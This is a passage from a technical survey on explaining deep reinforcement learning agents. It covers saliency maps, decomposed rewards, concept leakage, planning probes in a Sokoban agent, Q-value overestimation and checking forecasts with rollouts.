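Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess, using Stockfish, a program that searches possible moves and evaluates positions heuristically and is not a DQN. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 fairly strong club players, with or without a map of the pieces that mattered to Stockfish's move.

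| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Formula of Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Formula of Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

On these figures, a map that marks the wrong pieces is worse than no map. (The paper's text calls the maps based on Iyer and colleagues' formula marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures.) Since the program's move solves the puzzle, a good map also works as a hint. The result shows that SARFA marked pieces that matter to the tactic, but not that players understood how Stockfish had chosen the move.

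In another test, Puri and colleagues had three experts mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated these pieces from the others with an accuracy measure of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing a piece that the experts considered unimportant did not change this figure. Agreement with experts measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Here it may also be evidence of faithfulness, because each puzzle has a single right move and the experts and the program probably need the same pieces to find it.

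Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, which often matters in chess. Removing one piece at a time also misses combinations. If either of two knights is enough to protect a bishop, removing one changes nothing, so both knights get a score of zero.

### A DQN with attention built in

A designer who is free to change the network can make a form of attention part of the computation. Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, did this with their interpretable DQN. The network first turns the screen into a list of numbers, the embedding. For each action, it also stores a fixed number of keys, which are learned embeddings that act as typical situations, and each key has a value that never changes. The network compares the embedding of the current screen with the keys, gives each key a weight according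 to how well it matches, and computes the Q-value as a weighted sum:

Q(s,a) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_N v_N

If the keys for "left" have the values 0, 5 and 10 and the current screen gives them weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the Q-value of going left is 7.5. An engineer can see which typical situations the network matched to the screen, and can draw the keys to see what they represent. Besides the usual DQN loss, training includes a loss that makes the embedding detailed enough to reconstruct the screen, and another that spreads the attention over different keys.

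These weights produce the Q-value, as an ESP agent's predictions do. But they apply to keys, not pixels, and don't explain how the network turned the screen into an embedding.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared this built-in attention with masking on the same kind of network in Pac-Man. They used masking to find the action that each piece of food most supported, then combined these actions by vote, counting only food within a certain distance of Pac-Man. The result matched the network's choice in 39 per cent of states at the best distance, and in 30 per cent when they counted all the food with weights that shrank with distance. The best published figure for reconstructing actions from the attention was 31 per cent. Masking after training therefore did about as well as built-in attention, or somewhat better, though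 neither recovered most of the choices. Masking did much better, at 66 to 68 per cent, on a DQN that received the exact positions of the objects instead of an image.

### A separate map for each predicted reward

Saliency maps don't have to compete with predictions, because they can also show what on the screen led to a forecast.

Towers and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps inside the network. Each feature map is a coarse picture of where on the screen some learned pattern appears. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, set out the steps for a game-playing agent. One picks an output h, such as the score of an action, and averages its slope over all Z positions of feature map L_k to get a weight for that map:

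α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂h / ∂L_k(i,j)

The weighted sum of the feature maps, α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …, then shows where on the screen the influential patterns are. One suppresses its negative values, enlarges the result to the size of the screen, and lays it over the game as a heat map.

Grad-CAM only needs h to be a single number, so it works on any entry of a TRD list. Towers and colleagues made one map for the reward expected at step t + 1 and another for the reward at t + 40. On a Breakout screen, the map for t + 1 centred on the ball, while the map for t + 40 gave more weight to the bricks than to the ball. Subtracting one map from the other showed the shift clearly, whereas a map of the whole Q-value would have blended the two. The shift is reasonable because the ball's present position determines whether it is about to hit a brick but has little effect on where it will be 40 steps later.

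The evidence for these maps is that they match what a Breakout player would expect, which makes them plausible. They also describe the retrained agent, so the combination loses the advantage of leaving the original network unchanged. The same steps would work for a forecast of one type of reward or a single ESP prediction.

### Following attention through training

Most saliency studies show a few chosen screens from a trained agent, which makes it easy to select examples that support a particular explanation. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, quantified the maps and tracked them during training. "Attention" here means an object's share of the total saliency, not a component of the network. They used a method that passes the network's output backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed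 to it. They then summed the saliency of each object's pixels and averaged the result over 50 screens. Since the screens stayed the same throughout training, any change in the averages had to come from the network's weights.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, a variant called QR-DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. In Breakout, all of the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the replay buffer.

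The profiles suggested that the DQN and QR-DQN agents would be more vulnerable to a change in the bricks, so Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks to test this. Both kinds of agent failed almost completely, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. This is some of the best evidence for saliency maps on DQNs, because the maps indicated a weakness that the game scores did not reveal, and changing the game confirmed it. Many other claims based on saliency maps have never been tested this way, and some of those that were tested failed.

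The result for the score display may be compatible with Zahavy and colleagues' finding that DQNs depend on it. They measured its effect on the value estimates, while Beylier and colleagues measured its effect on play. Like the spare-life icon at Pac-Man's junction, the score could raise or lower all the Q-values together without changing the choice of action. The two groups also trained different networks, and recolouring the score doesn't change the number it displays.

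Chen and colleagues also used their voting method to follow DQNs through training on Pac-Man. A network that had not yet won a game already chose its moves largely in line with the positions of the ghosts, but not of the food. They conclude that the network learned to survive before learning to win.

Both studies required a list of objects to count. An input that nobody thought to list would first have to show up on an ordinary pixel saliency map.

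## Whether the agent acts on the predictions it gives as reasons

An engineer who explains the delivery robot's left turn by its low collision forecast could mean three things. The first is that the forecasts add up to the Q-values the robot compared. The second is that changing the collision forecast would change the choice, so that the robot would have gone right if the forecast penalty on the left had been 4 instead of 0. The third is that we know how the network arrived at the forecast, for instance by recognising an empty corridor in the camera image.

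Each claim needs its own evidence, because numbers can add up without affecting the choice, like the points credited to speed and battery life in the robot example. A forecast can also decide the choice even if nobody knows where the forecast came from.

| Method | Do the parts add up? | Would changing a part change the choice? | Do we know how the network produced the part? | Agent explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
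| Reward decomposition | Yes, to the Q-value | Yes, if the change outweighs the margin | No | A new agent, trained with the split |
| TRD | Yes, to the Q-value | Yes, if the change outweighs the margin | No, though saliency maps give hints | A retrained copy of a DQN |
| ESP | Yes, the shares add up to the preference | Yes, if the change outweighs the margin | No | A new agent, trained with the design |
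| Belief maps | In a table that starts at zero; not guaranteed in a deep network | No | No | The original, if the map was learned during its training |
| EFOs | Approximately, up to the horizon | No | No | The original, unchanged |

EFOs leave out everything after their last step. Ruggeri and colleagues show that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the missing part of the return is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in size for a horizon of H steps. With H = 30, this bound is about 0.4 for γ = 0.9 but 74 for γ = 0.99. The sum of the predicted rewards also approximates the return the policy will actually earn, not the Q-value the agent compared when choosing its action.

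For TRD, the last column matters most. Towers and colleagues found that their retrained agents' Q-values came close to those of the original DQNs, but agents with similar Q-values can still choose different actions. Where the two best actions are nearly tied, as they often are in Seaquest, a very small error could reverse their ranking. Anyone who uses a TRD agent to explain the DQN it came from should check how often the two choose the same action, though they can still do so for different reasons.

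### Replacing the predictions with noise

The belief network beside a trained DQN never feeds into the Q-values, so the agent does not use the network's predictions to choose actions. If a random number generator replaced the belief network, the agent would still take the same action in every state, and only the pictures would become meaningless. The same is true of the explainers that forecast EFOs.

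In an ESP agent, the random numbers would be the combining function's only input, so the Q-values and the agent's actions would become arbitrary. In reward decomposition and TRD, the random numbers would enter the sum directly.

The experiment shows that a belief map has no influence on the agent's choice, but the map can still correctly record what the agent expects. In a table that starts at zero, the shared updates keep the map consistent with the Q-values, so an agent that computed its Q-values from the map would behave identically.

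A deep belief network has no such guarantee. Its errors never affect the score, so good play is not evidence that the map is right. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* acknowledges that people could therefore attribute the wrong intention to a DQN and, in an extreme case, hold the wrong party accountable for an accident.

### Several ways to share out the same preference

When an ESP agent uses a neural combining function, each prediction's share of the preference depends on the method used to divide it. In the earlier example, the function multiplied two predictions, x₁ and x₂, which were (3, 2) for action a and (1, 1) for action b. Integrated gradients, which changes both predictions together, gave shares of 3 and 2. If we instead change them one at a time, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 takes the Q-value from 1 to 3, and then raising x₂ from 1 to 2 takes it from 3 to 6, so the shares are 2 and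 3.

| Route from b to a | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together, in a straight line | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 4 | 1 | 5 |

All three divisions are sound in the sense of Lin and colleagues, but they give different answers about which prediction mattered more. The network's computation doesn't determine which is right, because it multiplies two numbers for each action and doesn't follow any path from b to a. The straight line is a reasonable convention because it treats the predictions evenly and, here, also gives the average of the two one-at-a-time orders.

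The choice of route can also change the short explanation (MSX). Lin and colleagues' rule lists predictions from the largest share down and always includes at least one. Nothing counts against action a here, so the MSX would contain only the prediction with the largest share, which is x₁ on the straight line and x₂ if x₁ changes first.

### Making two actions equal in one respect

We can avoid choosing a route by asking only whether the agent would still choose action a if both actions had the same value for one component. To find out, we copy that component's value from action b to action a, leave everything else unchanged, recompute the total, and check which action ranks higher.

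If an agent chooses by adding up its components, one subtraction is enough to check whether removing a component would change its choice. Removing it reduces the preference by that component's difference, so the choice flips if the difference is larger than the whole preference. In the earlier MSX example, the differences were +5, +3, +1, −4 and −1, which add up to a preference of 4, so removing the +5 component would flip the choice.

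| Component made equal | New preference for a | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −1 | Flips to b |
| +3 | 1 | Stays with a |
| +1 | 3 | Stays with a |
| −4 | 8 | Stays with a |
| −1 | 5 | Stays with a |

The MSX consisted of +5 and +3, but removing the +3 doesn't change the choice, because the agent still prefers a by 1 with the +5 and +1 in place. The equalising test finds a point whose removal would change the choice, whereas the MSX lists only enough points to settle it. A user who assumes that the agent needed everything in the MSX to choose a would therefore be wrong about the +3.

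Testing one component at a time can also miss reasons. If three types of reward each favour a by 3 and nothing counts against it, equalising any one of them still leaves a preference of 6, although the three together are the entire reason for the choice. An engineer would therefore have to equalise groups of components as well. When the margin is narrow, equalising a single component can change the choice, and this may be true of several components. The drone in the TRD example preferred the coins by only 0.26, and the coins were ahead by between 0.86 and 0.95 at each of three time steps, so equalising any one of those steps would send the drone to the treasure chest.

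The test for ESP involves copying a prediction from one action to the other and running the combining function again. The result can depend on which action is changed. In the multiplication example, giving action a the lower x₁ of action b reduces its Q-value from 6 to 2, so the preference for a falls from 5 to 1. Giving action b the higher x₁ of action a raises its Q-value from 1 to 3, so the preference falls only to 3. In a closer decision, only one of these changes could reverse the choice.

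The altered predictions may also describe a future that can't happen. For example, they might pair the speed forecast for a spacecraft that does nothing with the landing forecast for one that fires its engine. The combining function may never have received such a pair in training, so its output may mean little, a problem plain addition doesn't have.

### Changing the weight on lying

These calculations cover a single decision. Over a whole game, a different choice leads to different later states, so only an experiment can show how changing one component affects the agent's play.

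Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, ran one with the card game Coup. Players can claim to hold cards they don't have, and they lose a card if an opponent challenges the lie. The agent was a DQN with a memory for earlier moves and separate forecasts for four types of reward: 10 points for winning, and 1 each for getting away with a lie, catching an opponent's lie, and provoking a mistaken challenge. It multiplied each forecast by a weight before adding them up:

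Q(s,a) = m₁Q_win + m₂Q_lie + m₃Q_challenge + m₄Q_bait

In training, winning had a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so the agent learned to predict its lies but did not use those predictions to choose actions. Keane and colleagues then varied only the weight on lying, from −5 to 5, and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting without further training.

At a weight of 1, up to 70 per cent of the agent's actions were lies. Higher weights produced more lies, and the win rate fell steadily. Negative weights reduced lying almost to zero and hardly affected the win rate. The researchers then had each version of the agent play another 19,500 games to identify its hardest opponents, and repeated the experiment against them. The agent won less often, but the pattern was similar.

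Keane and colleagues suspect that lying benefits the agent in only a few situations, so penalising it changes only a few moves, while rewarding it leads the agent to tell riskier and riskier lies.

The experiment is good evidence that a separately learned forecast can steer an agent in the way its label suggests. Giving the lie forecast a positive weight increased lying and giving it a negative weight nearly eliminated it, which random numbers with the same label would not have done. The experiment is weaker evidence about the agent's original reasons. Before the change, the lie forecast, like a belief map, had no effect on the agent's actions, so replacing it with noise would have changed nothing. The original agent lied because lying raised its forecast of winning. Testing the reasons an agent already has would require removing a forecast that had counted in its training.

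The forecast may also be inaccurate. The convergence proof in *Strategy Masking* covers the weighted total but not a component with a weight of 0. After the weight changes, the forecast still describes the old policy.

### Can a named prediction carry other information?

So far we have assumed that each number reflects only what its label describes. If a number labelled "collisions" also reflects something else, changing it may change the agent's choice for a reason other than collisions. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it in concept bottleneck models. These networks first score an input for human-named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use the scores to predict a class, such as a species of bird. ESP has a similar structure, with forecasts in place of concepts.

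Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They trained a concept network to estimate the probability that a digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. They then fixed this network and trained another to tell from the two probabilities alone whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concept questions was always no, so the odd-even network should have been right 50 per cent of the time, but it was right 69 per cent. The probabilities are graded, so they also show how much a digit resembles a four or a five, which reveals something about its shape.

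This matters for ESP because the concept network had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. ESP's separate losses offer the same protection, and the result shows that this protection isn't enough to prevent leakage.

The separate losses do prevent another way for extra information to enter the predictions. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained both stages together on a task that depended on three unrelated concepts, but supplied labels for only two. A network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, because training had pushed information about the missing concept into the scores for the other two. In ESP, the reward can affect the predictions only by changing the policy, which also changes the future they describe.

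But the combining function can still use information that the predictions reveal incidentally. Suppose the delivery robot predicts exactly 0.31 collisions only in a corridor with a slippery floor, and no feature covers slipping. A neural combining function could learn to lower the Q-value whenever the prediction is 0.31, and the explanation would wrongly give collisions as the reason. A weighted sum can't single out one value like this. Reward decomposition is even safer because it always adds its parts with fixed weights, so it has no combining function that could learn to decode them.

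Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the usual training objective, which makes each component predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input. An engineer who changed that component to test the effect of its concept would then change other information as well. They add a loss that pulls each component toward a value determined by its concept alone.

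ESP is already closer to this remedy than an ordinary concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model can give many different low probabilities that a digit is a four and be right each time. But if ESP forecasts 0.4 collisions and the true average is 0.3, the forecast is wrong and the prediction loss corrects it. This leaves less room for extra information in ESP's predictions, though some can remain in the errors and, as with the slippery floor, in the correct values themselves.

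*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that could help measure how much leakage remains. The test shuffles the concept labels among the images, so that they carry no information about the images, and retrains the model. If the model still classifies images better than chance, information must be leaking. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier one leaked strongly because its final stage read information from the continuous concept scores. For an ESP agent, one could shuffle the feature values among the stored steps, but chance would be the wrong baseline because even shuffled features can add up to a larger total when more steps remain in the episode.

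*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model otherwise can't use anything the list omits. One of the paper's models identified birds from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. An extra loss trained it to give the right answer when someone supplied the true concepts. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a model designed to avoid leakage, and it responded better to corrected concepts. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, compared with 2 when the first model was trained without the extra loss.

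This is a strong defence of such models for users who want to correct them, but a less convincing defence of their explanations, which leave out the unnamed numbers that also affect the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but considers it useful. ESP has no unnamed numbers at that stage. If its feature list is incomplete, the agent either plays worse or relies on information that the named predictions happen to contain.

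### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

To learn how a network arrives at a forecast, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that performs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It is not a DQN, and its design includes no explicit model of the game.

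The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the 32 activations for one square of the board. One kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the activations contained information about the agent's future moves. The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

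A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activations. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" on the squares of the short route, and its pattern for going the long way at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

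| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns sometimes worked, and their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the probes' patterns worked much more often in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes detect. This evidence comes from the agent's own activations rather than from a second network trained to describe the agent.

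The study also offers evidence that the agent forms its plan by searching. As the agent computes, the planned routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandons a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, the plan became more accurate. The evidence for search consists largely of examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plan affects the agent's moves.

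The result is compatible with the proof in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, which rules out recovering the expected future from Q-values but not from activations. One could apply the same method to the delivery robot by finding the activations that represent a trolley, altering them, and checking whether the collision forecast changes and the robot turns the other way. The method may work less well there than in Sokoban, where the grid makes it easy to guess what the activations for each square might represent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

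## What an explanation is worth when the agent's prediction is wrong

An agent's forecasts can be false even when it acts on them, as the Sokoban agent acted on its plans. The delivery robot turned left because it predicted no collisions there, but it hit a trolley. An engineer who reads that explanation learns which forecast to correct. But someone who has to decide whether to let the robot go left with a box of glassware learns very little, because the only support for the turn is the forecast that caused it.

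Suppose the robot picks the better corridor at nine junctions out of ten. A faithful explanation lists the forecasts that favoured the chosen corridor, whether or not the choice was right. A user who was 90 per cent confident in the turn before reading the explanation should remain 90 per cent confident afterwards, unless it includes details they can check, which it often does. For example, someone who has just walked past the trolley has information the robot lacks, so they can see that the collision forecast is wrong and stop the robot.

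*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes as separate things to explain. In its example, an agent follows the directions on signs. The distances on the signs don't affect its route, but they help an observer predict how well it will do. Similarly, the collision forecast explains the robot's behaviour, but the owner of the glassware is asking about the outcome.

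### Errors that show and errors that don't

Some false forecasts are easy to spot because they describe something impossible. The 131-feature Tug of War agent that Lin and colleagues trained sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. They suggest changing the network so that it can't output negative numbers. This would prevent the impossible forecasts, but a forecast of zero survivors can also be wrong, and that error would be harder to spot.

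*Beyond Value* (2022) describes a systematic way to look for such errors. Its agent also plays Tug of War, but it is not a DQN and builds a tree of predicted states before each decision. The developers wrote rules that every predicted state should obey and had a program check the states against them. One rule forbids soldiers on the field when there are no buildings to produce them. At the last decision before the agent lost one game, the program found 611 flaws in 3,680 predicted states. Another rule is that a base's health can never rise. The agent's predictions broke this rule most often when its own base was weak, which suggested to the developers that it needed more training in such situations.

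An agent can make a wrong prediction and still choose a good move, so checking its predictions can find faults that don't show in its play. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), a team of experts found bugs in an agent's predicted futures that its chosen actions did not necessarily reveal. The paper warns that such bugs are very hard to find in a tree of predicted futures without a procedure to narrow the search.

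The forecast "no collisions on the left" breaks no rule, so only someone who knows about the trolley would question it. An explanation can also fail when its forecasts are accurate. Suppose the robot predicts deliveries and collisions, and a leaking ceiling in the left corridor ruins the parcels. Both forecasts could be accurate and still not show that the route is bad, because no feature describes wet parcels. TRD needs no features, but it also misses any harm that the reward leaves out.

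### Why Q-values run high

The trolley changed the environment, which made a forecast wrong. Q-learning also tends to make errors when the environment stays the same, and these errors usually overestimate future reward.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for action a | Estimate for action b | Maximum |
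|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum of the estimates averages 0.5. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so with γ = 0.9 it trains the estimate for the action that leads to this state toward a value that is 0.45 too high on average. The error passes on to earlier states in the same way.

The overestimate usually grows with the number of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver consider m equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for 18.

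They also prove that the maximum can be too high even when the errors aren't random. If m actions are equally good, the errors add up to zero and the average squared error is C, then the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, four estimates could be 0.5 too high and a fifth 2 too low. Then C is 1, and the maximum is too high by exactly the lower bound, 0.5.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it. If the second set in the example has independent errors, its value for the chosen action averages 0. Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues built, lets the main network pick the action and the target network value it:

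y = r + γ Q⁻(s′,a*), where a* is the action a′ with the highest Q(s′,a′)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured the bias by comparing the networks' value estimates with the discounted rewards the trained agents went on to earn. The original DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose. In Pong it played optimally despite a slight overestimate, which is possible because an error shared by all the actions doesn't change their ranking. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate, and its median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of a human tester's, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

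The problem remains more than a decade after these results. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. Its target network is an older copy of the main network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two Q-functions, each of which estimates the value of the actions the other picks. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47.

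The two Q-functions shared most of a network. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each function its own network, the estimates often became too low, and the gain in overall score over Double DQN fell from 31 to 23 per cent. A user therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a little from every forecast, and more accurate values don't guarantee better play.

### Where the bias goes when the Q-value is split

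Both studies measured only whole Q-values, so the following account of how the bias would spread over the parts is inferred from the update rules.

In reward decomposition, training moves each part's prediction toward that part's own value for the action with the highest total. An action often has the highest total partly because its predictions err in its favour. The delivery robot would then tend to predict too much reward from deliveries and too small a penalty for collisions, the worst direction of error for someone who relies on its explanations. If one part is noisier than the others, its predictions would probably contain most of the bias.

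In TRD, the bias should depend on how far ahead an entry forecasts. Each entry after the first is trained on the one before it, so a forecast ten steps ahead has passed through ten choices of the highest total. The last entry is also trained partly on its own estimate, as an ordinary Q-value is. Much of the bias could therefore be in that last entry, leaving the near-term entries fairly reliable.

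An ESP agent could overestimate in two places. Its predictions could be too favourable, for the same reason as in reward decomposition. Its combining function also learns from a target that contains the highest Q-value, so it could produce an inflated total from accurate predictions. In that case, an engineer who checked only the predictions would miss the error.

A belief map that is consistent with the Q-values shares their bias. If a Q-value is too high and the rewards are correct, the map must contain too many visits to states with positive rewards or too few to states with negative rewards. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* lists systematic biases in the learning method among the reasons a belief map can differ from a simulation. It also gives a version for double Q-learning that keeps two maps and updates each together with its Q-table.

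EFOs should avoid this particular bias, because their updates use the finished policy's actions instead of the highest estimate. That helps users, but an engineer trying to find out why the agent chose badly could miss the overestimate.

### How accurate the named predictions are

Lin and colleagues tested the ESP agents' predictions throughout training. They ran the current policy to collect test states, then simulated every available action from each state to estimate the true GVFs. In all three games, the mean squared error was small by the end of training.

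In Lunar Lander and Tug of War, the prediction error fell throughout training. In CartPole, it rose sharply and then fell. The untrained agent dropped the pole almost at once, so its future was easy to predict, and prediction became harder as the agent learned to keep the pole up. A low error can therefore occur just because the policy leads to a future that is easy to predict.

The test covers rejected actions as well as chosen ones, which is a strength. But the states came from the agent's own play, so the average gives little weight to situations the agent rarely reaches, where an engineer is most likely to ask for an explanation.

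A small average error can hide large individual errors. In Ruggeri and colleagues' results for EFOs, the mean squared error of the forecasts was tiny, but the worst error reached about 0.78 for actions that the policy did not choose. An error of that size could mean forecasting a 10 per cent chance of an event when the true chance is 88 per cent. If one forecast in 10,000 were wrong by 0.78 and the rest were exact, the mean squared error would be 0.00006.

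A contrastive explanation subtracts one action's forecast from the other's, so an error in the forecast for the rejected action matters as much as an error in the forecast for the chosen one. Suppose the true risk of a collision is 5 per cent on the left and 10 per cent on the right, and the explainer predicts the left correctly but gives 88 per cent for the right. The explanation would then show an advantage of 83 percentage points for going left, when the true advantage is 5.

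Errors about rejected actions are also more likely to persist. If the robot wrongly expects the left corridor to be clear, it goes there and finds out. If it wrongly expects a collision on the right, it stays away. Apart from occasional exploration, it then gets no experience that would correct the forecast, and the user doesn't see the forecast fail.

For TRD, Towers and colleagues report the agents' scores and how closely their Q-values match those of the original DQNs. Neither measure tests the timing of the predicted rewards, since they can add up to the right total even if every reward is at the wrong step. An agent that closely matches the original DQN could also reproduce its overestimates. Towers and colleagues argue that the timing is right because it agrees with what people know about the games. They also provide videos of the forecasts changing over whole episodes, so a viewer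 can check whether the predicted rewards arrive, but they do not measure how often this happens.

Such a measurement would be fairly simple where the entries amount to probabilities. One could collect the forecasts that give about an 80 per cent chance of a reward six steps ahead and count how often a reward came at that step. If it came only half the time, the sharp peaks in the agent's forecasts would be overconfident.

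### Three failures: the forecast or its weight?

An agent can choose badly because its prediction is wrong or because it gives a correct prediction the wrong importance. These faults need different repairs, and three published examples show how well an explanation can distinguish them.

The clearest case is a blackjack agent in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. In one hand, the player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5. The agent's belief map for taking another card puts too much weight on going bust, and this error makes the agent stop drawing too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 above 21, so the player could go bust only by drawing again later, and is free to stop before then.

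The error here is in the forecast, because the rewards for winning and losing are fixed and the agent has no separate combining function that could value them incorrectly. This false prediction is more useful to a developer than a true one would be.

The second failure comes from CartPole. Lin and colleagues took a state in which the cart is close to the right end of the track and still moving right, with the pole nearly upright. Their ESP agent pushes left, and the main reason in the MSX is the cart's position. They then multiplied every input by −1, which mirrors the situation at the left end. The agent should now push right, but it pushes left again, toward the edge, and the MSX concerns the angle of the pole.

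They conclude that the agent puts too much weight on the pole and has not learned how important the left boundary is, presumably because it was rarely near that boundary in training. That may be right, but the shares can't establish it, because each share is a weight multiplied by a difference between two forecasts. The boundary's share could be small because the combining function gives too little weight to the boundary, or because the GVF network doesn't predict that pushing left will take the cart off the track.

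Because the game is symmetric, comparing the forecasts for a state and its mirror image can show whether the error is in the GVF network or the combining function. If the GVF network has learned both sides equally well, the two sets of forecasts should match once left and right are exchanged. If they match, the error is in the combining function. If the forecast for the left boundary is wrong, the GVF network needs correcting first. More training near the left end, which Lin and colleagues recommend, could help in either case.

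In the third example, the 17-feature Tug of War agent faces an opponent it did not meet in training. A large enemy force is attacking its bottom base, and it has 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, which is enough for a defence. It buys a single Baneling building for the bottom lane and loses the base and the game. Lin and colleagues compared this choice with buying two Marine and four Baneling buildings there. The agent predicted that the larger purchase would protect the base better, but the damage it expected its Banelings to do in the top lane if it saved its minerals for them contributed more to its choice.

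Lin and colleagues blame the agent's judgement of how much each lane matters. It had never lost to an attack like this in training, so it had little chance to learn the consequences of losing the bottom base. A second lost game shows the same pattern. The agent's top base had about 35 per cent of its health left, and the agent predicted that buying an Immortal building would reduce the damage there. It bought two Baneling buildings for the other lane instead, because it considered destroying the enemy's base more important.

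The weighting looks like the main fault in both games, but in the first game the top-lane forecast is also doubtful. The game ends when a base falls, so Banelings the agent plans to buy later can't do any damage if the bottom base is about to be destroyed. The forecast may have been accurate against the old opponent, who didn't attack in this way. To tell the two faults apart, one would have to play the position out against the new opponent.

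### Checking a forecast by playing it out

An engineer can check an explanation of why the agent preferred action a to action b by using rollouts, which are runs of the policy from a chosen state. The engineer saves the state in a simulator, forces action a, lets the policy continue, and records the rewards and features at each step. The averages over many rollouts show what action a actually leads to. The engineer then does the same for action b.

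The rollouts have to measure the same quantity as the forecast. They need the same discount factor and reward clipping, and they must run long enough to include the later rewards that matter. If the forecast describes a greedy policy, the agent should make no random exploratory moves after the forced action, because those moves could lower the return and make an accurate forecast look too optimistic.

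A single run is weak evidence about a prediction when the game involves chance. In *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent's value estimates for a version of Tetris were good for episodes of average length, too high for short episodes and too low for long ones. Correct averages would show the same pattern, since an agent can't know that a particular game will end early. If an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, an estimate from 100 rollouts is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 400 rollouts by about 2.5.

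Reporting more than one measure of error also helps. The average difference between forecast and outcome shows a general bias, but forecasts that are too high in some states can cancel out ones that are too low in others. Squaring the errors before averaging them prevents this, but a rare large mistake can still go unnoticed in the mean, so the engineer should also look at the worst cases.

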